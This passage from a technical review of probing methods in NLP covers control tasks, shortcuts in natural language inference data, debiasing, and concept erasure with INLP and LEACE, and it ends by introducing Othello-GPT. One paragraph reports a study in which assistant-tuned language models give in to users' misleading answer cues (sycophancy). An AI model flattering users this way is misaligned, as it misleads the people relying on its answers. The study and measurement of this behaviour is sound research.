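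With random weights, prompting hardly beats the 12.58% that comes from always guessing the most common tag, so the method seems to learn very little by itself. But prompting the trained model scores 74.48% on the control task, more than either probe. Prompting ranks last of the three methods on selectivity but first in the comparison with random weights.

All three methods also did much worse on the random tags when the model had random weights. The score on a control task therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers had already relied on this, since the same probe got different control scores on different layers. So a control task is better understood as measuring how easily a given probe can memorise words from a given representation, without separating the probe's contribution from the representation's.

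For ELMo, the untrained network gave the linear probe a higher control score than the trained layers did, but for GPT-2 it gave a much lower one. This is probably because Hewitt and Liang's untrained network still used ELMo's trained word embeddings, whereas Li's team reset all of GPT-2's weights, including the embeddings.

Control tasks are still used despite these objections. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built one for six African languages and applied it to seven language models, using a probe with 50 hidden units. Selectivity was positive at every layer for all the languages except Igbo, whose language family is poorly represented in the models' training data. Selectivity was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and fell slightly at the end. Part of that rise may have occurred because words became harder to recognise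 in higher layers, as they did in ELMo. They also probed for the topic of news articles, but used an untrained network as the baseline because a control task needs inputs that recur with the same label, and whole articles don't recur.

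## Sentence-pair models and the shortcuts in their training data

Even a probe that has learned little by itself may detect information that the model never uses. Researchers have studied this problem closely in models for natural language inference. Such a model receives a premise, such as "The pilot who thanked the nurse left", and a hypothesis, such as "The pilot left", and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

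Most of this research uses two datasets, SNLI (about 570,000 sentence pairs) and MultiNLI (about 430,000). Crowd workers read each premise and wrote a hypothesis for each of the three labels, and their writing habits left clues to the label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that a simple classifier given only the hypothesis predicted the right label for about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, compared with about a third for guessing.

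Negation is one of the clues that a sentence pair is a contradiction. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) reports that 58.4% of SNLI pairs with a negation are contradictions. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counts only 1,521 entailments with a negation word among 206,175 training examples from MultiNLI.

Another clue is word overlap. When every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label is usually entailment. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 pairs in MultiNLI's training set that fit this rule and 261 that break it. They built HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs, to test whether models follow the rule. It gives the wrong label for half of them, including pairs like "The pilot who thanked the nurse left" and "The nurse left", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

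"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) tested BERT and three older models, all trained on MultiNLI, on whether one sentence follows from another when the two share most of their words. All four models were nearly always right when the second sentence did follow from the first. When it didn't, they mostly scored below 10%, and BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap the subject and the object.

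A model may not rely on every pattern in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) selected ten patterns that predict a label in MultiNLI. They had a language model rewrite sentence pairs to remove each pattern without changing the correct label, and measured how each classifier's probabilities changed. BERT depended on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither depended on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it has an odds ratio of 10 with its label.

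New datasets still need checks for these shortcuts. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian cultures, guessing from word overlap got 57% of the unfiltered pairs right, but only 40% of the hard set left after filtering.

### Properties that the model has no reason to use

Probes can read a sentence's tense from models trained on natural language inference, and researchers often took such results as a sign that the models use tense for the task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by taking away any reason to use it:

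1. Select the MultiNLI pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences are in the past tense. This leaves 69,652 training pairs. Tense can't help to predict their labels because it never varies.
2. Draw an equally large random sample of MultiNLI, in which tense does vary.
3. Train the same kind of network on each set.
4. Freeze both networks and train probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences.

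They did the same for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and whether its object is. The table gives the probes' accuracy on a network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages the results. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Property | Pretrained word embeddings: property varies | Pretrained word embeddings: property constant | Random word embeddings: property varies | Random word embeddings: property constant |
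|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Keeping a property constant hardly affected how well the probes did. The probes hadn't just memorised words, because the words that carried the property in the test sentences didn't occur in the probes' training data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When the networks started with random embeddings instead, the probes did much worse, but still about equally well on both training sets.

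The scores in the last two columns are hard to interpret. Ravichander and colleagues compare them with chance, but an untrained network might also retain enough about a sentence's words to score above chance. The control was also imperfect. Their automatic method of finding tense agreed with the probe data's labels only 89% of the time, so some sentences in other tenses probably remained in the training set.

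A second experiment avoids both the embeddings and the labelling errors. The premise and hypothesis are strings of the letters a and b, and the right answer is "entailment" if both start with the same letter. A random half of the strings also have a c inserted at a random place after the first letter. The c is noise, so using it can only hurt, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks solved the task equally well but encoded the c less strongly. Spare capacity therefore seems to be part of the reason, since nothing in the training rewards a large network for discarding what it doesn't need.

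Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. Glocker and colleagues made the same point about X-rays, but their argument holds only for a linear probe on the last representation, where the model's own output layer is also linear. In earlier layers, a probe can miss information that later layers use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports such a case in image models that count objects. Probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer representations, yet replacing those representations changed the models' answers. In the final layer, the probes did well, but replacing the representations had no effect.

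### Predicting which feature a model will use

BERT's failure on HANS is puzzling because probes can read from its representations who did what to whom with over 90% accuracy. That information would be enough to avoid many of its mistakes. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that two quantities determine whether a model uses a shortcut or the proper feature after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. One is how easily each feature can be extracted before fine-tuning, which they measured by codelength:

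relative extractability = codelength of the shortcut / codelength of the proper feature

A ratio above 1 means the proper feature is easier to extract than the shortcut. The other quantity is the share of training examples that have the shortcut without the proper feature. These conflict examples are the only evidence in the training data that the shortcut doesn't work.

The first experiments used sequences of ten numbers, in which the shortcut was the presence of a 2. The shortcut's codelength was about 0.4 kilobits for 200,000 examples. When the proper feature was the presence of a 1, with a codelength of 0.3 kilobits, a small network learned to rely on it once 0.1% of the training examples were conflict examples, in which the shortcut fails. When the proper feature was that the first and last numbers match, with a codelength of 398 kilobits, the network kept making mistakes even when a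 large share of the training examples were conflict examples.

The main experiment tested language models on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The researchers used templates to generate sentences for 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the proper feature was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was that the noun just before the verb is singular. For each pair, they did the following:

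1. Measure the codelength of both features.
2. Generate 2,000 training sentences that have either both features or neither, so that each feature predicts the label perfectly.
3. Add conflict examples at seven rates from 0% to 50%, and fine-tune the model at each rate.
4. Record the lowest rate at which the model gets an almost perfect score on new sentences, including conflict examples.

They then calculated the rank correlation between the codelengths and this lowest rate across the 20 pairs.

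| Model | Correlation with relative extractability | Correlation with the shortcut's codelength alone |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 |
| Older network with fixed word embeddings | −0.58 | −0.49 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 |

The correlations are negative because a model needs fewer conflict examples when the proper feature is relatively easy to extract. When the proper feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, the models used it even without conflict examples. For RoBERTa and GPT-2, knowing how hard the shortcut is to extract was almost as useful as knowing the ratio.

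This may also help explain the failure on HANS. The 261 pairs that break the overlap rule make up less than 0.1% of MultiNLI's training set, and overlap is probably much easier to extract than the grammatical relations a model needs instead.

The researchers measured codelength before fine-tuning and tested behaviour afterwards, so the result is good evidence that measuring a model's features can predict which one it will rely on. However, the classifiers they used to determine codelength weren't probes in the strict sense, because training them could change all the language model's weights. Codelength here therefore measures how quickly the model can learn a feature, which resembles fine-tuning more than reading a frozen representation does. Lovering and colleagues also say they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Showing this would require changing a feature's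 extractability and checking whether the model's behaviour changes too.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) probes language models before they are fine-tuned on new relations built on ones they already know. The better a linear probe could read the known relation's answers from the pretrained model, the better the fine-tuned model applied the new relation to new cases (correlations of 0.91 to 0.93). How well the pretrained model could recall those answers was a weaker predictor (0.63 to 0.74). When the fine-tuned models were wrong, their answers also tended to match the probe's output. This supports the idea that fine-tuning builds on what is already easy to extract, although the study doesn't test a shortcut against a proper feature.

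The share of misleading examples alone seems to be a poor predictor of how much a shortcut will hurt a model's performance. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) used three common methods to train models on mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They planted shortcuts at rates of 10% and 90%, and the models often, but not always, did worse at the higher rate. Differences in extractability may partly explain the exceptions.

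### Better answers with a more visible shortcut

Several training methods aim to make a model less dependent on shortcuts. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested whether they also remove the shortcut from the representation. The methods all start with a weak model that learns mostly the shortcut, for example because it is very small. They then use its predictions to steer the training of the main model. Two of them work as follows:

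- **Product of experts** multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales them to add up to 1. Training adjusts the main model so that this combined prediction is correct. The main model then works alone on new examples.
- **Debiased focal loss** multiplies the main model's loss on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the weak model's probability for the right label. With γ = 2, an example that the weak model gets right with p = 0.9 counts for 0.01, and one with p = 0.1 counts for 0.81.

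The researchers fine-tuned BERT with these and related methods, froze it, and trained a linear probe to detect whether all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. Half the probe data had this property. They report compression, which is the codelength without a probe divided by the codelength with one. Higher compression means the shortcut is easier to extract. The table shows some of the results for MultiNLI. The last column is accuracy on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading.

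| BERT's training | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy where overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 1.4 | 59.7% | |
| Pretraining only | 1.9 | 77.4% | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Fine-tuning made overlap easier to extract. All eight debiased models encoded it even more strongly, although they did better on the misleading pairs. Raising γ to discourage the shortcut more increased the compression further. The increase was fairly specific to the shortcuts, since the debiased models on average encoded nine general properties of sentences, such as tense and length, about as well as the ordinary model.

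Mendelson and Belinkov go further and conclude that the more a method improves a model's answers, the easier the shortcut is to extract from the model's representations. The evidence for this is weaker. The correlation was positive in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76. For the seventh, negation words in MultiNLI, it was −0.26. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, too few for any of them to be statistically significant on its own at the 5% level. On SNLI, two methods improved the answers while making overlap slightly harder to extract.

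### How both can happen at once

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) repeated the probe experiment in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* and got similar results. They explain that these methods change how likely a label is given the shortcut, not how the model represents the shortcut. As with Models A and B in the first section, the difference can be in the output layer alone.

That explains why the encoding needn't weaken, but not why it grows. One possible reason follows from the arithmetic of product of experts. Suppose that 90% of the pairs with full overlap are entailments, which is odds of 9 to 1, but the weak model is overconfident and gives them 99%, or 99 to 1. Multiplying probabilities also multiplies odds, so the combined prediction has the right odds only if the main model contributes odds of 1 to 11:

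99 × 1/11 = 9

The main model therefore has to shift its predictions away from entailment whenever the words overlap, and it can do this only by detecting overlap. After the weak model is removed, the main model does better on the misleading pairs because it still relies on overlap, but as evidence against entailment.

Mendelson and Belinkov report accuracy only on the pairs where overlap gives the wrong answer, so their figures can't rule this out. A model that never answered "entailment" would score 100% on those pairs. On HANS as a whole, a model that always gives the same answer scores only 50%, and so does one that reverses the overlap rule. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, a variant of product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on all of HANS from 52% to 65%, so at least some of the improvement must be real.

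A model can also improve while encoding a shortcut less strongly. Lyu and colleagues trained BERT to represent examples similarly when they share a label but differ in their shortcut features, and differently when they have similar shortcut features but different labels. The probe's compression score for overlap fell to 2.8, compared with 3.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.7 to 4.3 with three earlier methods. Their method also did better than the earlier ones on examples where the shortcuts fail. So a rise or fall in the probe's score doesn't show whether debiasing has worked.

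Removing the shortcut outright can reduce accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava used a form of linear erasure on the patterns that BERT depended on, and its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about 15 percentage points. Word overlap is useful evidence for most pairs, and the directions that encode it may carry other useful information. Training a new last layer, which worked well for the bird classifiers, lowered BERT's score on MultiNLI by 3.4 points and didn't make it noticeably more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the grammatical patterns the task requires are too spread out for a new last layer to reweight. A new last layer did help on a dataset of toxic comments, where the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group, raising worst-group accuracy from 59% to 72%.

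### Larger language models

Larger models also encode information that their answers don't reflect. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer picked the right answer from about 50 candidates in 74% of the cases where the model had chosen a wrong one. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) offers an explanation based on Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training. A probe can learn whatever direction best separates two answers, but the model can use only the direction given by the difference between the two answers' weights in its output layer. Early in training, these directions may not match. Pythia's representations encoded whether a subject was singular or plural before its output reflected it.

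Removing a direction that a probe finds may therefore have little effect. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) reports this for language models that judge the quality of texts. Probes could predict which text was better, but removing the probes' directions from every layer hardly changed the models' judgements. The researchers take this as evidence that the models don't use the features the probes found. However, they changed only the representation of the last token (a word or part of a word), so the models might have relied on similar information elsewhere.

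Encoding and behaviour can also grow together. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a user's remark that C is probably the answer. They compared five pretrained models of 7 to 9 billion weights with versions further trained as assistants. In four of the five families, the pretrained model gave in to the cues at most 4% as often as the assistant. In the fifth, Qwen 2.5, the pretrained model gave in about one and a half times as often as the assistant.

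They then trained linear probes to predict which questions the assistant would give in on. For suggested answers, the average AUROC in those four families was 0.70 using the pretrained models' representations and 0.83 using the assistants'. For five other kinds of cue, it rose from 0.54 to 0.73. The researchers describe the increase as three- to fivefold, but this seems too high because they subtract the effect of question difficulty only from the pretrained models' figures.

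The contrast with Mendelson and Belinkov is smaller than it looks, because their probe detects whether the shortcut is present in the input, while the 2026 study's probe predicts whether the assistant will follow it. The 2026 probe's score should therefore be higher for the assistant.

An intervention provides better evidence that the assistants use these directions. When the researchers subtracted the directions from the representations, the assistants correctly answered 7% to 20% of the questions where they had previously given in, compared with under 5% for random directions. The researchers limited the strength of the change so that at least 90% of the correct answers stayed correct, and a stronger change might have corrected more answers. The remaining errors could also depend on information that a single direction doesn't capture.

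## Removing parts of speech from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's representations to find out whether the model uses them when it predicts the word.

The standard version of BERT represents each word by 768 numbers at each of its twelve layers. Elazar and colleagues used linear probes to find the directions in the last layer that predict a property, then removed those directions. They passed what was left to BERT's unchanged output layer and counted how many words it still predicted correctly. The researchers who removed patient attributes from X-ray models instead trained a new classifier after each removal.

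### Iterative nullspace projection

The removal method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. A linear probe with weights w responds only to the part of a representation x that lies along w. Subtracting that part leaves the probe with nothing to go on:

Px = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] w

For example, suppose a representation has two numbers and the probe's weights are (0.6, 0.8). The point (1, 2) gets a score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) moves the point to (−0.32, 0.24), where its score is 0. This projection moves every point onto the line where the score is 0, which is the probe's nullspace.

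When a property has k possible labels, the probe has one weight vector per label. If W is the matrix whose rows are these vectors, the projection is P = I − W⁺W, where I is the identity matrix and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. This projection removes up to k directions at once.

One projection is rarely enough, because a new probe can usually predict the property from other directions. INLP therefore repeats the step:

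1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Compute the projection onto its nullspace and apply it to all the representations.
3. Train a new probe on the result.
4. Stop when a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on embeddings of words associated with men or women. A linear classifier at first separated the two groups perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, because INLP removes only the information that linear classifiers can use.

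### Two controls and six properties

Any large change to a representation might make BERT worse, so Elazar and colleagues used two controls. First, they removed the same number of random directions. If this lowers accuracy as much as removing the property does, the drop is no evidence that BERT uses the property. Second, they restored the removed labels by appending 32 numbers encoding the correct label to each representation, and trained the output layer to use them. If accuracy returns, the missing label is enough to explain the drop. If it doesn't, the projection has probably removed other useful information too.

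The experiments covered six properties: each word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, its fine-grained part of speech, its coarse part of speech, whether it belongs to a name, whether it starts a phrase, and whether it ends one. The input included the words BERT had to predict, and BERT got about 94% of them right before any property was removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words predicted after removal | After random removal | After restoring labels |
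|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00% | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% | 73.78% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.50% | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% | 92.68% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.34% | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% | 97.26% |
| Names | 93.53% | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% | 96.06% |
| Phrase starts | 85.12% | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% | 96.96% |
| Phrase ends | 83.09% | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% | 96.93% |

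Removing fine-grained parts of speech cut BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%, far below the 56.47% left after removing random directions. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to 92.68%. Adding the labels without removing anything improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so a full recovery would be closer to 97% or 98%.

The kinds of mistakes BERT made also suggest that it uses parts of speech. In a second version of the experiment, BERT had to guess hidden words from context. Removing the coarse tags lowered its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT then often replaced grammatical words with words of the wrong part of speech, such as "rotate" for "and" or "final" for "a".

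The probe recognised phrase starts with 85.12% accuracy, compared with 59.25% for always guessing the more common label. Yet removing this information slightly raised the share of words BERT predicted correctly, from 94.00% to 94.21%.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of removal (absolute value 0.09, p = 0.87). Elazar and colleagues conclude that a high probe score doesn't mean that the model uses the property. The results for phrase boundaries support this, but the correlation adds little because, with six properties, only a rank correlation of almost 0.9 would have been statistically significant.

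The raw drops also depend on how much the researchers removed. Ranking the properties by the number of directions removed gives exactly the same order as ranking them by damage. Subtracting the damage done by random removal raises the rank correlation between damage and probe accuracy to 0.58. This is still not significant, but it is weak evidence that damage and probe accuracy are unrelated. Elazar and colleagues caution against comparing the importance of different properties because they removed a different number of directions for each.

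### A replication that removes less

For fine-grained parts of speech, INLP removed 585 directions from a 768-dimensional representation. Such a large change makes it hard to say what caused the damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with INLP and two methods that change the representation less.

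One of these is mean projection, which Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. Two of the replication's three authors also worked on that paper. For each label, mean projection takes the average representation of the words with that label, subtracts the average of all the other words, and removes the resulting direction. It doesn't train any probes, and with 45 tags it removes at most 45 directions.

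The other method is least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023). It also makes the average representation the same for every label, but changes the representations as little as possible. The table shows how many words BERT predicted correctly after each removal, followed by the result of removing the same number of random directions instead.

| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
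|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.74% / 4.67% | 79.49% / 93.98% | 86.82% / 93.71% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.60% / 4.86% | 65.39% / 93.85% | 70.96% / 94.01% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 72.95% / 90.21% | 86.87% / 94.05% | 90.18% / 93.95% |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the original test gave no evidence that BERT uses them. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted removal did more damage in every case, and random removal had little effect. Restoring the labels brought accuracy to about 97% with both of these gentler methods.

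However, the random control for INLP was probably too harsh. This time INLP removed 779 directions for grammatical relations and 765 for fine-grained parts of speech. Removing the same number of random directions would leave none of the 768 dimensions in the first case and only three in the second. INLP's directions overlap much more. When BERT couldn't see the words, removing 900 of them reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 440. Removing equal numbers of directions therefore doesn't guarantee equally large changes, and the failed control is stronger evidence about INLP than about BERT.

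The second control is also weaker than it looks. After INLP removed the fine-grained tags, restoring them raised accuracy to 92.23%, even though the tags had failed the random control. Training the output layer may repair some of the damage whatever its cause. Restoring the labels after a random removal would show how much of the damage this training repairs.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't repeat the experiments on names and phrase boundaries because they couldn't get the data. They report a single run for each setting but say other runs gave similar results.

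### How LEACE works and what it guarantees

Belrose and colleagues prove that a linear probe can't beat the best constant guess if the average representation is the same for every label. The proof applies to convex losses, including the one used for logistic regression. With a convex loss, a probe's average loss over the examples with a given label is never smaller than the loss at its average prediction for those examples. A linear probe's average prediction is the same as its prediction for the average representation. So if every label has the same average representation, the probe can do no better than make the same prediction for every example. Conversely, if no linear probe can beat the best constant guess under any convex loss, the average representations must be equal.

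There are many ways to make the averages equal. LEACE uses the one that moves the representations the shortest mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − A⁺QA(x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation, and A whitens the representations so that they vary equally in every direction. Q keeps only the part that is correlated with the labels, and A⁺ reverses the whitening. Subtracting the result from x removes that part.

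Mean projection also makes the averages equal, but the two methods can affect a model very differently. Model B from the first section computes 0.6s + 0.8t, where the shortcut t matches the right answer s in 90% of cases. Like the removal method used on the X-ray models, LEACE turns (s, t) into (s − 0.8t, 0), which raises B's accuracy from 90% to 100%. Mean projection removes everything along the direction (0.8, 1). B's weights point in almost the same direction, so its score shrinks to nearly zero. The small remainder always has the wrong sign, so B's accuracy falls to 0%. Both methods change B's answers, which correctly indicates that B uses t, but the change in accuracy doesn't measure how much.

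The same example shows the limits of the guarantee. After LEACE, the first number is 0.2 or −1.8 when t = +1, and −0.2 or 1.8 when t = −1. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression can't learn anything about t from this number. But a multilayer probe can recover t perfectly from these four values. Even answering with the number's sign is right 90% of the time, which is possible because the guarantee covers convex losses, not accuracy.

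A linear probe can also succeed within a subset of the data. If s = +1, the number is 0.2 or 1.8, so a single threshold separates the two values of t. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that INLP might hide gender in a dataset as a whole but leave it recoverable among nurses. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) confirms this problem on real data, where linear probes could hardly detect a property overall but could sometimes detect it within one class of the main task.

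LEACE changes a model's representations so little that Belrose and colleagues could apply it to every layer in turn. They used it to remove information about parts of speech from LLaMA and Pythia, two families of language models, and measured the average number of bits the models needed to predict each byte of text. For the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, this rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. For the 12-billion-weight Pythia, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits.

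A predictor that uses only token frequencies has a loss of 2.66 bits on Pythia's data. A model missing only part-of-speech information should do at least that well, so some of Pythia's loss must have another cause. Removing a property from every layer probably gives the later layers representations unlike any they processed in training.

### Damage to models that never used the property

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, raise the more basic objection that INLP also removes any correlated features the probe has picked up. They prove that a probe can pick up such features even if the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. This can happen because many training methods look for the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups, and a correlated feature can widen that margin.

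The two-number example from earlier shows how this can change a model. Suppose the model answers with the sign of the first number and ignores the second, which carries the property. A clean probe for the property would have weights (0, 1), and projecting out that direction wouldn't affect the model's answers. But because of a correlation in the data, the probe has learned (0.6, 0.8). Projection then changes the first number from x₁ to 0.64x₁ − 0.48x₂. The points (1, 2) and (1, −2) used to get the same answer. Now their first numbers are −0.32 and 1.6, so the answers differ. The removal has made the model depend on a property it used to ignore and changed its accuracy. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the model used the property all along.

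Kumar and colleagues tested this on models whose training did not reward using the property. For MultiNLI, they fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect contradictions on data in which the presence of negation words never varied. They then used INLP to remove negation, with probe data in which negation and contradiction were correlated to different degrees. The classifier eventually did no better than random guessing whenever the two were correlated, but not when they were uncorrelated. On two sets of tweets, where the properties were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

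Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. In an experiment with artificial text, INLP was stopped when the classifier's accuracy began to drop. By then, adding or removing the property in the input changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before INLP was applied.

Removing random directions can't detect this error, since it is unlikely to remove the correlated features that the model relies on. Restoring the labels is a better check, because a label that is only correlated with the answer can't fully replace the lost features. Balanced probe data should also help, as they did for the bird classifiers.

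### Flipping a property instead of removing it

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) argue that removing properties causes the worst problems and that changing them works better. They tested whether BERT chooses a singular or plural verb to match the subject. They used separately trained probes to check how fully each intervention changed the subject's number, and how well it preserved the number of another noun just before the verb. They trained these probes on data in which the two nouns' numbers were unrelated, so that the probes wouldn't confuse them.

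| Intervention at the last layer | Target changed as intended | Other noun preserved | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

All scores run from 0 to 1, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two. AlterRep uses the same probe directions as INLP but pushes each representation to the other side of the probe's boundary, for example from singular to plural. BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time before the intervention and almost never after it.

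Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does worse because it produces representations that no sentence could. An English subject can be singular or plural, but it always has some number. Their first measure may therefore be somewhat unfair to INLP, which is designed to make newly trained probes fail, not to make existing ones uncertain. But BERT's output layer was also trained before the removal, so the results from existing probes are relevant to how BERT responds. Kumar and colleagues' objection also partly applies to AlterRep, which disturbed the other noun too.

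### Which of the original conclusions stand

BERT does seem to use information about parts of speech when it predicts words. The result holds with two gentler methods, and the errors on grammatical words are as expected. But the effect is much smaller than first reported. Removing the 45 tags lowers accuracy by 23 to 29 percentage points, not 82, and removing the 12 coarse tags lowers it by 4 to 7 points, not 32. For grammatical relations, the replication provides better evidence than the original, in which random removal lowered accuracy nearly as much.

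BERT may still be relying on something other than the part of speech itself. Nouns and verbs differ in meaning as well as grammar, and the difference between their average representations includes everything that separates them. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this when they call the information they remove an approximation of the property.

Their general warning about probe scores also holds, although the evidence for it comes more from individual comparisons than from the correlation. In the replication, the probe was slightly more accurate for the coarse tags than for the fine ones (92% against 90%), but removing the coarse tags did much less harm.

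### What a null result can mean

Removing phrase boundaries did not affect BERT's accuracy, and it changed the predicted probabilities no more than random removal did. This doesn't mean that BERT never uses phrase boundaries.

BERT might use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, before the removal. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words and removed phrase boundaries from one layer at a time, word prediction worsened most after removals in layers 5 to 7. With the words hidden, even removing phrase starts from the last layer had a small effect. It lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.46%. A null result therefore applies only to the layer and task tested.

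Later layers can also rebuild a property from the information that remains after it is removed. Using unmasked input, Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech tags from each of the first seven layers, one layer at a time, and trained new probes on the layers above. These probes were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than probes trained without the removal.

This is possible partly because linear removal leaves non-linear traces, which later layers can use. Elazar and colleagues hoped that researchers would eventually replace INLP with a non-linear method. Several now exist, but Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) point out in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that earlier ones offered few guarantees that the property was gone. They train one network to compress a representation and another to reconstruct it from the compressed version and the property's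 label. A penalty pushes the compressed version towards statistical independence from the label. They prove that if the reconstruction and the independence are both perfect, the compressed version has lost the property and nothing else. But the proof assumes that everything else in the representation is unrelated to the property, which is rarely true of language, and training may not achieve perfect reconstruction or independence.

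Non-linear removal can also damage correlated features. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) try to limit this by moving each representation only in directions along which its natural neighbours vary, so that it still resembles something the model could have produced. Across 119 combinations of models and properties, this generally improved the balance between removing the target and preserving other properties.

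Finally, a model may store the same information more than once. If a probe reads one copy and the model uses another, changing the copy the probe reads won't affect the output. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) found such redundancy in BERT. It estimated how much information a word's representation holds about the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The first 384 numbers held 2.2 units, the last 384 held 2.6, and all 768 together held only 2.7.

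INLP partly deals with redundant copies of a feature by training new probes until none succeeds, but methods that change a representation with a single probe don't. Tucker and colleagues switched off random parts of the probes' input during training, so that the probes had to learn every copy. An earlier study had found no sign that a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions uses sentence structure. When Tucker and colleagues used their probes to change the sentence structure encoded in that model's representation, its answers changed.

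## Board positions in a model trained on Othello moves

When Elazar's team removed part-of-speech information from BERT's representations, they could only check whether its predictions got worse, which can happen for many reasons. Changing a property instead of removing it allows a more specific test, if researchers can predict how the output should change. Board games make this possible because the rules determine which moves are legal in any position.

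In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs of their colour on a board of 64 squares. The game begins with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and Black moves first. A new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who can't make such a move misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move.

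In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves and gave it no information about the board, the colours or the rules. The model has eight layers and represents each move by 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 "words", one for each square that starts empty.

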